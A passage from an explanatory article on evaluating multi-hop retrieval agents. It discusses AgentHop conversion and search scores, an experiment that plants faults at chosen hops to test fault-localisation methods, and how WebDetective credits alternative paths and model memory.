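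A low conversion rate may mean that the agent opened the right paper but the wrong section, rather than that it misread the evidence. GPT-5.4 opened both papers on 64.3% of the two-paper questions, but found the relevant sections in both on only 45.4%. A run also counts as wrong if the agent reaches its limit before answering, and Gemini-3 Flash ran out of tokens on 28% of all questions.

Memory and guessing can raise conversion too. Without any tools, the leading commercial models answered 49% to 73% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini-3 Pro's scores imply that it correctly answered more than half of the questions for which it had not opened every needed paper.

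AgentHop's search score is also a weak measure of how well an agent writes queries. When Park and colleagues removed keyword search from three agents, accuracy fell by only 3 to 10 points, because following citations was usually enough to find the papers.

### Planting a fault at a known hop

When someone reads a failed rollout to find the faulty hop, there is usually no certain answer to check the diagnosis against. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, created one by planting the faults themselves. They stopped an agent at a chosen hop, corrupted what it had retrieved, and let it continue. Some faults removed the evidence or replaced it with irrelevant text, while others added a false or outdated claim.

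On three-hop MuSiQue questions, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of these attempts, often because a later search made up for the fault. The table shows how often different methods found the planted fault in the remaining attempts. All the methods had the reference answer.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 | Fault at hop 2 | Fault at hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the rollout | 26% | 25% | 43% |
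| Software repairs one hop at a time and checks the answer | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Software blames the first hop whose passages lack the final answer | 91% | 0% | 0% |

One method picks the first hop that lacks the final answer as the one that failed. Early hops rarely contain the final answer, so this method almost always picks hop 1, which makes it look excellent when hop 1 failed and useless when a later hop did. The other two methods are more informative, but for failures at hop 2 they did no better than choosing one of three hops at random. The samples are small, with 43 failures at hop 1, 36 at hop 2 and 21 at hop 3.

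An error is harder to locate once the agent has acted on it. If the agent uses the wrong country in its next query, the later passages will also be about that country. Correcting the original hop alone may not fix the answer, because the later hops still contain the mistake.

Methods disagreed even when the planted fault was a single changed name. In one question, the agent had to identify East Timor and then its president. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" at hop 2 with a person's name, and the agent reported that it couldn't find the president. The language model selected hop 3 as the fault, while repairing hop 2 alone correctly identified it. Repairing a hop and letting the agent search again from there pointed to hop 1.

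All the planted faults in the table affect the retrieved text, so the experiment doesn't show whether these methods could recognise a bad split. Its results are still a reason to be cautious about explanations based only on reading rollouts, including the claim that most AgenticRAGTracer failures began with a bad plan.

### When the agent takes another path

An agent can also leave the annotated path without making a mistake. In one WebDetective question, the agent must find the compilation album that includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended path goes from the novel that inspired the title to a single featuring the song, then to the album. An agent could instead go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in its discography. A test that required the page about the single would record a missed hop, even though the agent found good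 evidence.

WebDetective gives a language model all the pages the agent opened. If the model can answer the question from them, WebDetective counts the agent as having sufficient knowledge, whatever path it took. This is fairer than requiring fixed steps, but it depends on the model recognising when the evidence is enough, which models don't always do well.

AgentHop's recall score has no similar allowance. The agent can reach the needed papers by any route, but it gets no credit for finding the same fact in a different paper. An average of 311 papers are within two citations of the starting point, so some may well repeat a needed fact.

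An unexpected number of steps doesn't prove that a hop failed either, though it is a reason to inspect the rollout. AgenticRAGTracer found that right answers usually took about as many steps as the question had hops, but the number an agent needs also depends on its memory and on what each search returns.

Testing a model's memory separately doesn't fully solve this either. WebDetective credits an agent with a fact if its model can complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". The model may fill in "Chad" when prompted this way but never produce his name while the agent is trying to find Kane's father. WebDetective would then record sufficient knowledge and a failure to use it, even though the agent's actual mistake was not identifying the brother as a fact it needed.
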